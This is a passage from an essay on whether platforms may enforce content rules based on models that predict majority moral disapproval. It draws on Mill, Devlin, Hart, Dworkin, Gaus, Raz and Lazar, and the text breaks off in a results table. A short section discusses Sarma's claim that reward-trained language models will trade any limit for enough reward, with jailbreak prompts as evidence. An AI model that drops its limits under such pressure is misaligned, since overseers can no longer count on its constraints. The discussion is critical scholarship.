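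In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people may force an adult to do something, or to stop doing it, only to prevent harm to others. This is now called the harm principle. Mill said that if an act would be right "in the opinions of others", that is a reason to argue or plead with the person, but not to use force. In a commentary printed with the passage in the course reader *HUL 360* (Burra, 2018), the philosopher John Kleinig notes that the principle applies to everyone, not only to lawmakers. It therefore covers a platform. Harm is necessary but not sufficient to justify interfering, since some harms are too small to be worth punishing.

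The principle would achieve little if disapproval itself counted as harm. Majority opinion would then justify deleting a message if 70% of users were upset just to know it existed. Mill's defenders therefore usually define harm more narrowly, for example as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. A credible threat meets that definition, as does abuse that drives someone out of a discussion, but a tasteless joke usually doesn't.

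### Devlin's case for enforcing a shared morality

The best-known argument against Mill arose from a dispute over British law on sex between men. In 1954 the government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden to review the laws on homosexuality and prostitution. Its 1957 report recommended, by 12 votes to 1, that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private be decriminalized. The report held that some private immorality is "not the law's business". Parliament did not adopt the committee's recommendation for England and Wales until 1967.

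Patrick Devlin, then a judge, attacked the report's reasoning in a lecture. The argument of Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, can be set out in four steps:

1. Shared ideas hold a society together, including ideas about right and wrong. If people lose their basic agreement about these, the society disintegrates.
2. A society may use the law to protect anything essential to its existence, as it does when it punishes treason.
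3. It may therefore use the law to protect its shared morality, and no area of private life is beyond the law's reach in principle.
4. The content of that morality is whatever twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree on unanimously after discussion.

Devlin accepted that an immoral act may do no visible damage. A man who gets drunk at home every night may hurt nobody else, but a country where half the population did so would be a different place, and nobody can say in advance how many drunkards it takes before society may step in. His argument also did not require the shared morality to be correct. A non-Christian in England had to accept monogamy because English society had built its family life around it, whether or not Christianity was true.

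Devlin also wanted the law to be used with restraint. It should allow as much freedom as the integrity of society permits, respect privacy where possible, and punish only what lies beyond the limits of tolerance. To justify punishment, he wrote, it is "not nearly enough to say that a majority dislike a practice". People must feel real reprobation and have judged calmly that the practice injures society. The New York Review of Books quotes his evidence to the Wolfenden committee, in which he could not recall ever having sent a man to prison in such a case.

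The platform therefore can't rely on Devlin, although he is the most famous defender of enforcing shared morality. He explicitly rejected majority opinion as the test, and observed that nine people out of ten may disapprove of what the tenth is doing and still think it none of their business. His jury, which must be unanimous, is also much harder to satisfy than a 70% threshold. If 70% of the public condemn an act, the chance that twelve random jurors all condemn it is 0.7<sup>12</sup>, or about 1.4%. The chance is 28% at 90% disapproval and reaches 50% at about 94%. These figures are rough because they assume that discussion changes nobody's mind.

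### Hart's objections and Devlin's reply

Whether a society may enforce its morality is itself a moral question, and Hart argued in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) that nobody can answer it by pointing to what the society believes. Some societies have condemned association between black and white people and punished it by law, but their shared belief doesn't settle whether they were right to. Hart therefore distinguished positive morality, which a society actually accepts, from critical morality, the principles used to judge what it accepts. He credited Devlin with offering a critical principle, that a society may do what it must to survive, but doubted it because a society devoted to persecuting a minority might be better if it ceased to exist. Unlike Devlin, a platform that defends removing content because "most users want it deleted" cites only positive morality and offers no principle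 for enforcing it.

Hart also explained why coercion needs a justification. Punishment deprives offenders of things it would normally be wrong to take from them. The threat of punishment restricts many more people, who obey out of fear. On a platform, these include people who decide not to post something.

Hart's factual objection was that Devlin had no evidence. In the part of the lectures that Burra excerpts, Hart says that no reputable historian has found that private departures from accepted sexual morality destroy societies, and compares the idea to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Devlin seemed to assume that morality is a single web, so that someone who breaks a sexual norm is likely to steal or kill as well. Hart agreed that no society could survive without some shared morality, such as rules against violence, but it doesn't follow that a society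 needs every part of the morality it has. A change in sexual morals is more like a peaceful constitutional reform than a violent overthrow of the government.

When Devlin published the lecture in a book, he replied in a footnote, which Burra also reprints. He argued that departures from shared morality can threaten society, as subversive acts can, even though not every one does, so neither can be placed beyond the reach of the law in advance. He also argued that enforcing morality would not stop it from changing, because the law can change with it.

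This reply preserves the claim that no area of life is permanently off limits, but leaves it with little practical use. Almost any widespread behaviour could damage a society under some circumstances, so justifying punishment for a particular practice would require evidence that the practice is causing such damage, which is what Hart had asked for. No such evidence has emerged from England and Wales since 1967. Public opinion on homosexuality changed enormously, and the society did not disintegrate.

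Devlin's supporters can fall back on the "conservative thesis", which needs no evidence that society would collapse. The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* describes it as the view that a majority may defend its moral environment from change because it values that environment. This is probably the closest position in the debate to premise 3. It is quite attractive for a small forum, where people join for the atmosphere and anyone who dislikes it can easily go elsewhere. It is much less attractive for a country, or for a platform that people need for work, because the minority has to live in an environment chosen by others.

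### When a consensus is only a prejudice

Ronald Dworkin objected to Devlin on different grounds in a 1966 article, "Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals". He accepted that a community's morality deserves some weight in making law. But as *objectivity in law and morality* (2014) recounts, he attacked the idea that public opinion is enough to show what that morality is.

Dworkin argues that a person who takes a moral position must be able to give reasons for it, and that some reasons don't count. Prejudice doesn't count, such as the view that some people are inferior because of a trait they can't help. Neither does mere disgust, a factual belief based on evidence too weak for the person to accept elsewhere, or repeating what "everyone knows". The position must also be sincere and fit the person's other judgments. Someone who condemns gay men for breaking a biblical rule but ignores the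 Bible's other rules has given a reason that isn't really theirs. Lawmakers should therefore examine the reasons behind a moral consensus before acting on it.

Devlin gave a partial answer to this in the lecture. He required the public's judgment to be honest and dispassionate, and its disgust to be "deeply felt and not manufactured". But he thought moral judgments were ultimately feelings, not conclusions of an argument, so it made no difference to the law whether they were correct. A defender could add that most people can't give a philosopher's reasons for beliefs they hold sincerely, and that ignoring those beliefs for that reason would let the educated decide moral questions. This is a fair objection to setting the standard too high, but it doesn't justify relying on a consensus based on a factual mistake, which anyone can correct without a philosophical education.

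Dworkin's test is particularly hard to apply to the predictions of moral prediction models, because their training data usually record verdicts without the reasons for them. If 70% of respondents call a message unacceptable, some may object to a threat in it and others to the author's accent, but both objections count equally toward the score.

Opinion about who won the debate has shifted toward Devlin. *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* (Lacey, 2022) reports that criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought Hart had won outright, but that well over half of the contributors to a leading journal's 2013 anniversary issue thought Devlin had the better of the argument. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had already defended Devlin in *Devlin Was Right* (1999). This revival gives limited support to enforcing predicted opinion. Many recent legal moralists hold that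 the state may punish conduct because it *is* wrong, not because people believe it is. On that view, a prediction of public opinion matters only as evidence of what is wrong, and the public has often been mistaken.

### A model that predicts the jury perfectly

Suppose a model could predict without error whether Devlin's jury, twelve random members of the public, would unanimously find any given act intolerable after discussion. Premise 1 would no longer be in doubt. Most of premise 2 would also hold, because jurors who call an act intolerable mean more than that it is wrong, but they might still disagree about the sanction.

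A perfect model that anyone could consult would even fix a problem with real juries, because people would know before they acted exactly what the jury would say. In *Shaw v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1961), the House of Lords upheld the convictions of a man who had published a directory of prostitutes, including one for conspiring to corrupt public morals. Hart complained that almost anything people did together had become a crime if a jury later considered it immoral, so nobody could know beforehand what was legal. He compared this to a German law of 1935 that allowed punishment according to "sound popular feeling".

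Hart's other objections would remain even if the model were accurate. It might correctly predict that all twelve jurors believe a practice endangers society, but their belief may still be false. In a segregated town, it might also correctly predict that every juror finds an interracial marriage intolerable. A less accurate model would do less harm there, because the authorities would overlook some of the couples.

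A better model would make Ronald Dworkin's objection easier to meet, at least in part, because it could also predict the jurors' reasons, or what they would conclude after someone corrected their factual mistakes. The operator could then discard verdicts that rest on disgust or error. But it would have to decide which reasons count as prejudice, and no prediction of opinion can settle that. The corrected verdict would also not be one the public actually holds, so the operator couldn't defend it as the community's own judgment.

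Automation would also remove restraints that Devlin depended on. He wanted the law to be slow to act on new moral questions, because the indignation might fade by the next generation. He saw the haphazard way police detect private offences as a further reason for moderation. He also valued the way juries soften harsh laws. For example, a man under 24 accused of sex with a girl under 16 had a defence if he could prove he had reasonable grounds to think she was older. Devlin reported that juries hardly ever convicted men who tried this defence, although it should have been difficult to prove. A perfect model would predict such acquittals, but a controller that checks every message and updates its predictions overnight would lack the other two restraints, slowness and haphazard detection, unless its operator built them in.

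### When a shared norm does bind

Premise 3 is not true in general, but people do sometimes have to follow a norm because others follow it. It matters whether this obligation depends on what people commonly do or on what they commonly approve of, because a model that predicts one may be useless for predicting the other.

Driving on one side of the road is the clearest case. If a share *q* of drivers keep left, a driver who also keeps left is in the path of 1 − *q* of the oncoming cars, and one who keeps right is in the path of *q* of them. If *q* is 0.99, keeping right creates 99 times as many conflicts as keeping left. This calculation depends only on how people drive. If most drivers thought it morally better to keep right but went on keeping left, everyone should still keep left. Coercion is easy to justify here, and Mill would support it too, because a driver who breaks the rule endangers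 others.

Fairness also depends largely on behaviour. People in a queue each accept a short wait so that nobody has to fight for a place, and someone who pushes in benefits from their restraint without showing the same restraint. If everyone praised queueing but nobody did it, a person who walked to the front would be taking advantage of no one. Robert Nozick (1974) argued for limiting this principle. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, but you don't owe them a day of your time merely because you enjoyed listening. The duty to be fair is clearest when people have chosen to take part, as they do by joining a queue.

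Approval matters more in Valentini's *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (2024), which summarises her 2023 book. She argues that a norm can bind people because respecting others includes respecting their commitments. In her sense, a norm exists when enough people in a place publicly believe that everyone ought to act in a certain way and firmly intend this to be the general standard. Others then have an obligation to comply if the commitment is authentic and morally permissible and complying isn't too burdensome for them. On this view, a visitor to a Hindu temple should take off even clean, brand-new shoes out of respect for the worshippers. Stronger considerations can outweigh the obligation.

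Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, tests the idea on cases where safety and fairness seem to give no reason to comply. Her father-in-law once stopped at a red light in rural Germany late at night, with nobody in sight. She admits that most southern Italians would see nothing wrong with driving on. In a more persuasive example, a family uses your barbecue while you are away from your tent, then cleans it and puts it back. You lose nothing and never find out, yet they seem to have wronged you, and she thinks only the shared norm about property can explain why. Adams, in *Moralism and Realism*, criticises the project for assuming that every such obligation must rest on a more general one.

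Even if Valentini is right, her theory supports much less enforcement than one might infer from a disapproval score. In her view, a norm has moral force only if people are sincerely committed to it, so a norm that people follow only because they wrongly believe that others accept it has none. Commitments that result from coercion or brainwashing don't count either. A score of 70% doesn't show whether the commitments behind it are sincere and uncoerced. And having an obligation to comply doesn't mean that others may force you to. The worshippers may reasonably criticise a visitor who keeps his shoes on, but it doesn't follow that they may remove his shoes by force.

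### Rules that everyone has reason to accept

Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), dealt with a harder problem: how people who disagree deeply about morality can still hold one another to common rules. When one person demands that another obey a rule, and blames them if they don't, the first person claims authority over the second. Gaus thought that this is compatible with treating people as free and equal only if each of them has sufficient reason, in terms of their own values, to accept the rule. The comparison is with having no binding rule on the matter. Writing ∅ for no rule and ≻<sub>*i*</sub> for "person *i* has reason to prefer", a rule *r* is eligible only if

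*r* ≻<sub>*i*</sub> ∅ for every member *i* of the group.

Suppose the residents of a building disagree about noise at night. Seventy per cent are parents, who want quiet from 10pm but would accept 11pm or midnight rather than have no rule. The rest are musicians, who prefer midnight and would accept 11pm, but would rather have no rule than a 10pm one. A model trained on residents' opinions might well predict that most of them consider drumming at 10:30pm unacceptable. But the 10pm rule is not eligible, because the musicians have no reason to accept it. The 11pm and midnight rules are both eligible. Gaus let actual practice decide between eligible rules, so if the residents have come to observe 11pm, they may hold each other to that rule.

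Gaus therefore gives a role to both approval and behaviour. An operator could apply the idea by asking users whether they would prefer a particular rule to no rule, and checking each group's answers separately instead of averaging them. A survey could only approximate what Gaus had in mind, because he was concerned with the reasons people would recognise after reflection, not with their first answers.

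Requiring everyone's acceptance may give too much power to people who do well without rules. A user who enjoys insulting others might prefer no rule against insults. A defender of Gaus can reply that this user also has to consider being insulted, but that won't persuade someone who is never a target. The defender can also reply that pure malice isn't the kind of reason that counts. This is plausible, but it requires judging which reasons are acceptable, as Dworkin's test did.

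### Community standards in court

Courts in the United States have used shared opinion as a legal test for decades, with limits. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court held that material is obscene, and therefore unprotected by the Constitution, only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying "contemporary community standards", must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. The work must also depict, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct defined by state law, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The standards can be local, so jurors in Mississippi need not accept a depiction that people in Las Vegas would tolerate.

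A moral prediction model could help estimate whether a community would find a work prurient and offensive. It couldn't determine whether the work has value, because the Supreme Court held in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that a work's value doesn't vary with local opinion. Judges can also overrule a jury about what is offensive. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Court threw out a conviction for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge*, although a local jury had found it obscene. American law treats community disapproval as necessary but not sufficient for banning a work as obscene. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Court went further and struck down a ban on same-sex sexual conduct, holding that a majority's traditional view of a practice as immoral is not a sufficient reason to prohibit it.

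"Standards" can also mean either what people approve of or what they do. In a 2008 obscenity case in Pensacola, Florida, a defence lawyer planned to use Google search data to show that residents were more likely to search for "orgy" than for "apple pie". The data would have been good evidence of what residents looked at in private, but weaker evidence of what they would say a neighbour should be allowed to sell.

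Canadian courts used to judge indecency by what the community would tolerate. This was already a better test than disapproval, because it depended on what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians seeing or doing, even if they disapproved of it for themselves. The Supreme Court replaced the test in *R v Labaye* (2005). Jean-Paul Labaye ran a Montreal club where members had group sex on a private floor behind a locked door, and lower courts had convicted him of keeping a place for indecent acts. The Supreme Court acquitted him by seven votes to two.

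The majority considered community tolerance too difficult to apply objectively, since judges tended to fall back on their own views. Prosecutors now had to prove harm, or a significant risk of it, to a value recognised in the constitution or similar fundamental laws. Examples included confronting unwilling members of the public with the conduct, encouraging antisocial behaviour, and physically or psychologically injuring those taking part. The harm also had to be serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society. This wording resembles Devlin's, but prosecutors had to prove the damage rather than infer it from public disgust. The two dissenting judges wanted to keep the tolerance test and rejected harm as the only ground for a conviction.

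A perfect model of Canadian opinion would have solved the problem of measuring tolerance, but the majority might still have been intolerant of people who were hurting nobody. That risk is the stronger reason for the change.

### Five cases

The theories agree about some norms and disagree about others. The table shows what each theory suggests about making people comply. For Valentini, it shows whether people have an obligation to comply, since her theory doesn't by itself justify force.

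| Case | Mill | Devlin | Valentini | Gaus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the wrong side | Yes, it endangers others | Yes, for public order rather than morality | Obligation | Yes, everyone prefers a rule to none |
| Jumping a queue | Rarely, since the harm is small | No, people find it annoying but tolerable | Obligation where people are committed to queueing | Yes, if everyone prefers queueing to a scramble |
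| Noise at night | Yes, if it costs others their sleep | Yes, for public order | Obligation, unless quiet costs too much | Only for hours that everyone prefers to no rule |
| Private consensual sex | No | Only if a jury would find it intolerable | No obligation to abstain | No, those affected prefer no rule |
| An offensive joke | Only if it harms someone | Only beyond the limits of tolerance | Perhaps, in a group committed to avoiding such jokes | Depends on whether the joke's tellers accept the rule |

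Hart would mostly side with Mill here, although he would let the law do more to protect people from themselves. He also distinguished public nuisances from private conduct. Ronald Dworkin's test applies wherever an answer depends on people's convictions, and it makes the most difference in the case of private sex. A 1959 jury might have found sex between men intolerable, but many jurors would have given reasons that Dworkin excluded.

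An accurate model of disapproval could give private sex and loud music practice at night the same score in a conservative town. None of the theories in the table would treat them alike just because their scores match. The noise reaches people who are trying to sleep, and a reasonable rule against it would take only a few hours of practice from the musicians. A lifetime without partnered sex is a far greater sacrifice, and the neighbours gain only the knowledge that someone has complied.

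The joke is the case most like the platform's message, and whether a ban is justified here depends on the setting. In a support group for bereaved parents, jokes about dead children can do serious harm, and nearly everyone who joins would accept a rule against them. On a general platform, 70% of people may find the same joke offensive, while its teller and his friends have no reason to accept a ban. The platform could instead hide the joke only from people who object. If the joke is part of a campaign against a particular user, it can do harm by Mill's standard even if most people find it funny.

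### Aspirations instead of local norms

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in the workshop paper *Position*, argue that developers should not align AI with people's aggregated preferences, worldwide or local, because the values people hold often sustain corruption, prejudice and failing institutions. They propose a fixed "floor" of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. AI systems could adapt to local culture in language and manners, and on questions such as individualism versus collectivism, but not where local values conflict with the floor. The paper is about how to train AI systems, not about using predictions to punish people, but its central claim contradicts premise 3 because it implies that wide acceptance does not make a norm worth acting on.

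Their examples support that claim. They cite estimates that same-sex activity is criminal in 67 countries and that well over two billion adults belong to national majorities with anti-gay views. A model that correctly predicted those majorities' judgments would give a gay teenager the wrong advice, and a controller that acted on its predictions would do more harm.

But the paper sometimes treats common behaviour as common approval. Kazeev and Phan cite, as evidence of what people prefer, surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt call it common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections. Many of those respondents may hate the practice. Behaviour and approval can differ widely. In a given month, about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline, but only about 30% of adults believe that physical punishment is necessary to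 raise a child properly. Some parents may hit their children without thinking it necessary. Where people disapprove of what they do, an accurate prediction of their approval would support reform.

Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that their floor is a product of Western culture. They concede that it comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against something other than opinion. For example, accuracy can be checked against the facts, and competence against results. This answers the charge that the floor is just another set of preferences, but it doesn't show why these four standards, rather than others that can also be checked, should override what people want.

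More seriously, the floor doesn't exclude enough. For Kazeev and Phan, lawfulness mainly means that rules are predictable and apply to everyone equally, and they stress that it doesn't require obeying every unjust statute. But a government can enforce a ban on gay sex predictably and equally, and a system that reported couples to the police under such a ban could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would still apply. Those limits would protect the couples, but they aren't part of the floor. Explaining why the system should not report couples requires a principle about how people may treat each other, such as Mill's.

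## Who has the authority to enforce

Suppose a town has a justified rule against garden bonfires after 8pm, with a £50 fine, and you light one at 9pm. Your neighbour may ring the council or ask you to put the fire out, but he may not collect the £50 himself. Premise 4 is that the operator of an enforcement controller is in the council's position, not the neighbour's.

### Standing, power and legitimate authority

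*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same to you. A platform has this power over the people who post on it. The paper also defines governing as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. On that definition, a platform that deletes messages governs its users, even if its staff don't think of themselves as governing.

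Standing means being the right person to respond to a particular wrong. If you lie to a friend, that friend has standing to respond, while a stranger usually doesn't. A platform can claim some standing because it hosts the conversation, much as the host of a dinner may ask a rude guest to leave.

Philosophers understand legitimate authority, the right to make and enforce decisions for others, in stronger and weaker ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes the weakest as a liberty, meaning the authority is justified in issuing rules and enforcing them by coercion even if nobody has a duty to obey. A stronger version adds the power to create duties, as when a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 mph and drivers then have a duty to keep to it. The strongest adds a right to rule, so that people owe obedience to the authority itself.

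A platform needs only the liberty to enforce its rules, because it can delete a message without claiming that the person who posted it had a moral duty to obey them. Premise 4 is therefore easier for a platform to meet than for a state, and owning the platform goes some way towards meeting it. But ownership justifies less as the platform's power grows. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, measures power by how large its effects are, how much of a person's life it covers and how many people it reaches.

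When many institutions use the same software, a single error or decision can affect people in all of them. Suppose 100 forums each have a 10% chance of wrongly banning a certain kind of joke. If they decide separately, about 90 can be expected to allow it. If they all use the same model and threshold, the average error rate is the same, but there is a 10% chance that every forum bans the joke. Lazar gives a real example in COMPAS, software that informs decisions about holding defendants before trial in the United States. The head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could do this except through courts and legislatures.

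### Agreeing to the rules

The most familiar source of authority is consent, and nearly every platform asks for it when people join. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher A. John Simmons holds that behaviour counts as consent only if everyone understands it as consent, it is clear how and when to consent, consenting is not difficult, and the consequences of refusing are not too severe. Clicking "I agree" easily meets most of these conditions, though few people read what they are agreeing to.

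The harder condition to meet is that people can refuse without losing too much. David Hume compared citizens who are said to consent to their government by staying in the country to a man who was carried onto a ship while unable to resist, and who must obey the captain or jump into the sea. Someone who dislikes the rules of a chess forum can join another one, but a freelancer whose clients are all on one platform is closer to the man on the ship. Commitments made to avoid a terrible outcome often still bind people, as when they pay for health insurance, but an insurer has to state what it covers. Users have little idea what they are agreeing to when the terms let an operator remove whatever it considers unacceptable.

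Some enforcement doesn't depend on consent. Functionalist theories of authority hold that a state may coerce people who never agreed to its rule when that is necessary for a morally urgent end, such as securing basic justice. A platform could use a similar argument to justify removing credible threats, even from people who reject its rules. It could hardly justify removing tasteless jokes this way, because removing them isn't morally urgent.

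### Could an accurate predictor have authority?

Joseph Raz's theory of authority seems, at first sight, to suit a good prediction model. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes his problem as how subjecting your will to someone else's could ever be justified. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that someone normally has authority over you if you would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by working out those reasons alone.

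Under the dependence thesis, directives should rest on reasons that the people following them already have. For example, people already have reason to contribute a fair share, and a tax authority tells them how to do it. Under the preemption thesis, a directive replaces those reasons in people's thinking rather than being weighed alongside them, so someone who receives a fair tax bill shouldn't recalculate what they owe and then average the two figures.

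A moral prediction model could meet Raz's test for authority for some people on some questions. A newcomer to the United States who wants to avoid seeming rude has reason to care about what Americans on average consider appropriate. Strimling and colleagues found that language models estimate this well, so the newcomer would probably do better by following one than by guessing. On Raz's account, authority can vary by person and question, so the model could have authority over the newcomer but not over a comedian who knows the audience better than the model does.

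The difficulty is that accuracy about opinion isn't accuracy about reasons. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about whether an act is wrong by predicting the majority view. Let *a* be the share of cases in which it predicts that view correctly, and *m* the share in which the majority is right about the act. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, someone who follows the model judges acts correctly in this share of cases:

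*a* · *m* + (1 − *a*) · (1 − *m*)

If a model predicts the majority's judgment correctly 95% of the time (*a* = 0.95) and the majority is right 90% of the time (*m* = 0.9), the model's answer is right 86% of the time. A person who would be right 80% of the time alone would therefore do better to follow it. If the majority is right only 70% of the time, the model's figure falls to 68%, and that person would do better to ignore it. Even perfect prediction would raise the 68% only to 70%. Once a model predicts the majority well, its accuracy on moral questions depends mostly on how often the majority is right, which more training data can't improve.

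Raz's service conception also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises the theory over this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A user could check the model's accuracy against a poll, but checking how often the majority is right about contested moral questions would require an agreed list of right answers. If there were one, the platform wouldn't need the model.

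Raz limited the thesis to matters where getting things right is more important than deciding for yourself. You should choose your own friends, even if a team of government psychologists might choose them better. The same seems true of what you say in a political argument or at a parent's funeral, even if a model could suggest words that fewer people would mind.

Stephen Darwall's objection is the most damaging for enforcement. A financial adviser may know far better than a client how to invest, so the client would do well to follow every instruction. Yet the adviser can't demand compliance, and a client who buys the wrong shares doesn't have to answer to the adviser for it. Raz replied that his thesis was about when people have a duty to follow directives, and that such a duty need not give anyone a right to claim obedience. That may save the theory, but it doesn't help the platform, which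 wants to impose a penalty. At most, a model that meets Raz's test is qualified to advise. The operator's power to ban people doesn't give it a right to demand obedience either. The threat of a ban gives users a reason to comply, but people also have a reason to obey a dictator's child if the dictator punishes anyone who disobeys, and that doesn't give the child authority over them.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

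Another approach looks at how an operator makes decisions and whether the people affected can check and challenge those decisions. Lazar argues that good aims are never enough to justify governing people. Even if a platform deleted only messages that should be deleted, its power would be in tension with individual freedom, equality and people's ability to govern themselves collectively. To resolve this tension, the right people must use the power and follow proper procedures. Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out that those who govern them do so legitimately.

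A platform that deletes a message owes the author notice, reasons and an appeal. People who aren't told that their posts have stopped reaching anyone can't object. The author must be able to assess the reasons, and someone with the power to restore the message must hear the appeal.

Controllers make all of this harder, for reasons Lazar sets out. Companies keep their systems secret, the systems have too many parts for one person to follow, and even specialists can't say why a large model gives a particular output. *Lecture I* (2024) goes further and doubts that the most powerful AI systems could satisfy a publicity requirement at all. But whether an explanation is adequate depends on what its audience needs it for. Someone whose message was deleted needs to know which rule the platform applied, what in the message it objected to and how to show that it was mistaken, but doesn't need an account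 of the model's internal workings.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) asks what makes a decision-maker's reasons good enough. He calls a decision-maker accountable to someone if it must justify its conduct to that person and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. But someone's standards must settle what is adequate. If the operator's own standards do, accountability becomes a formality, and if the affected person's do, anyone with unusual views can veto a decision.

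Binns borrows a solution from political philosophy called public reason, which requires the justification to rest on principles that all reasonable people could accept, whatever else they disagree about. So being right doesn't settle whether you may force others to comply. In an example Binns takes from David Estlund, even if the Pope really had direct knowledge of God's will, that wouldn't make it permissible to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

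Public reason also limits which complaints are valid. In one of Binns's examples, a letting agency removes a religious bias from its software, and a tenant who used to benefit from the bias finds it harder to get a flat. The tenant has no valid complaint, because not everyone could accept religion as a reason for special treatment. Similarly, a user who posts threats can't invalidate a rule against threats by saying they reject it.

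### Why "most people would disapprove" is a weak reason

A platform might tell a message's author, "We deleted your message because we predict that 70% of users would find it unacceptable." Even if this is true, the author doesn't learn what was wrong with the message, so they can't correct it or avoid the same fault next time. They also have little basis for an appeal. If the platform had said that the message threatened someone, the author could show that it quoted a song. To dispute the prediction, they would have to show that the real figure was lower, which would mean paying for a poll.

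The platform would have a much better reason for the sanction if its members had voted on a written rule. A defender can point out that democracies impose majority decisions all the time, and that a citizen who loses a vote gets no better explanation than the count. This is a serious argument, because people with different values can all accept majority rule as a procedure. But the losing side in an election had a vote and a chance to campaign, and it can try again at the next election. The person who wrote the message had none of these, and neither did the 70%, because the platform only predicted how they would react and then chose the sanction itself.

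Sometimes disapproval is itself the relevant fact. A support group could reasonably tell a member that most of the others find a particular phrase painful to read, because that pain is the reason to avoid the phrase. In other cases, the platform can use the model only to find messages worth checking. If it then removes a message, it can give the author a reason drawn from a rule, such as "this message reveals a private address".

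### Who answers for the decision

Someone has to answer for the reasons behind a moral judgment, and Talat and colleagues object that in a system like Delphi nobody does. A crowd worker who calls an act wrong can defend the judgment or take it back. But the model combines thousands of such judgments and applies the result to new cases. The workers don't control the new verdict or know about it, and it may be one that no individual holds. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns similarly that when AI is used in public life without justifications, identifiable authorship and a real chance of reconsideration, the result is "governance by no one".

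The operator is responsible for the model, as a haulage company is responsible for its lorries, so the technology doesn't inherently create a gap in responsibility. But everyone involved can easily shift the blame. The annotators can say that they judged other acts, the developer that it only supplied a score, the platform that it only enforced what its users think, and the users that they never saw the message. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nathan Adams thinks that an authority has standing to issue commands only if it is trustworthy and recognises the responsibility that comes with changing what others must do. A company can accept that responsibility by naming the person who decides appeals and by compensating people for wrongful bans. If it says instead that the algorithm decided, it gives up one of its grounds for claiming authority.

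A more radical argument is that AI systems can't respond to norms at all. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) holds that an agent needs two abilities to be governed by a norm. It must treat some limits as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere compensates for crossing them, and it must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. Sarma argues that language models trained on human feedback have neither ability. Their training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and all other goals into a single reward number, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any limit. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. And because the system always selects an output that scores well, it never stops on the grounds that continuing is forbidden. Sarma concludes that these systems are instruments and cannot be accountable.

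The argument has a gap, because how developers train a model can differ from how it works afterwards. Training adjusts the model's weights to increase a reward, but the finished model doesn't usually calculate rewards when it answers. Sarma makes this distinction for people, noting that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced minds that pursue other things and can hold back from pursuing them. It isn't clear why training couldn't do the same. Sarma replies that a disposition produced by such training is still only a weighted preference, and cites the "jailbreak" prompts that get models to do what they normally refuse. But people also abandon their principles under pressure, and we don't conclude from this that they never had any.

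The mathematics doesn't rule out absolute limits either. A system can choose the best action from among those that break no rule:

maximise *u*(*x*) subject to *v*(*x*) = 0

Here *u*(*x*) is how useful action *x* is, and *v*(*x*) is 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. No amount of usefulness makes up for a violation. Sarma accepts that engineers can add such constraints but regards them as management from outside, because a finite list of rules can't anticipate every situation. That is a fair point about rules, but it makes the dispute about what deserves to be called an agent. Sarma also holds that an observer could confirm that a system doesn't respond to norms but never that it does, which would make the thesis hard to refute whatever future systems did.

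Premise 4 depends little on whether Sarma or the critics are right, since both can agree that an operator, not its model, must answer for a deletion. Sarma also warns, more practically, that under time pressure the people who are supposed to check the model's work stop judging cases and instead check whether the output looks right, so nobody in the system exercises judgment. Sarma discusses a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, in which plaintiffs allege that an algorithm led the company to refuse care that patients' doctors considered necessary, although its contracts promised that clinical staff would make the decisions.

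### Do people accept AI enforcers?

People seem to prefer AI enforcers to human ones in some roles. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments about companies that appoint a checker to make sure they follow ethical rules, such as a ban on forced labour. In the first four, some participants read that the checker was an AI system, and others read that it was a human executive with the same training and duties.

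| Participants | Company | Mean rating with AI (1–7) | Mean rating with human (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259 adults | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 203 students | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| 193 students | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 299 adults | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 601 adults, no history given | Athletic shoes | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| 601 adults, history of putting profit first | Athletic shoes | 3.49 | 3.19 |

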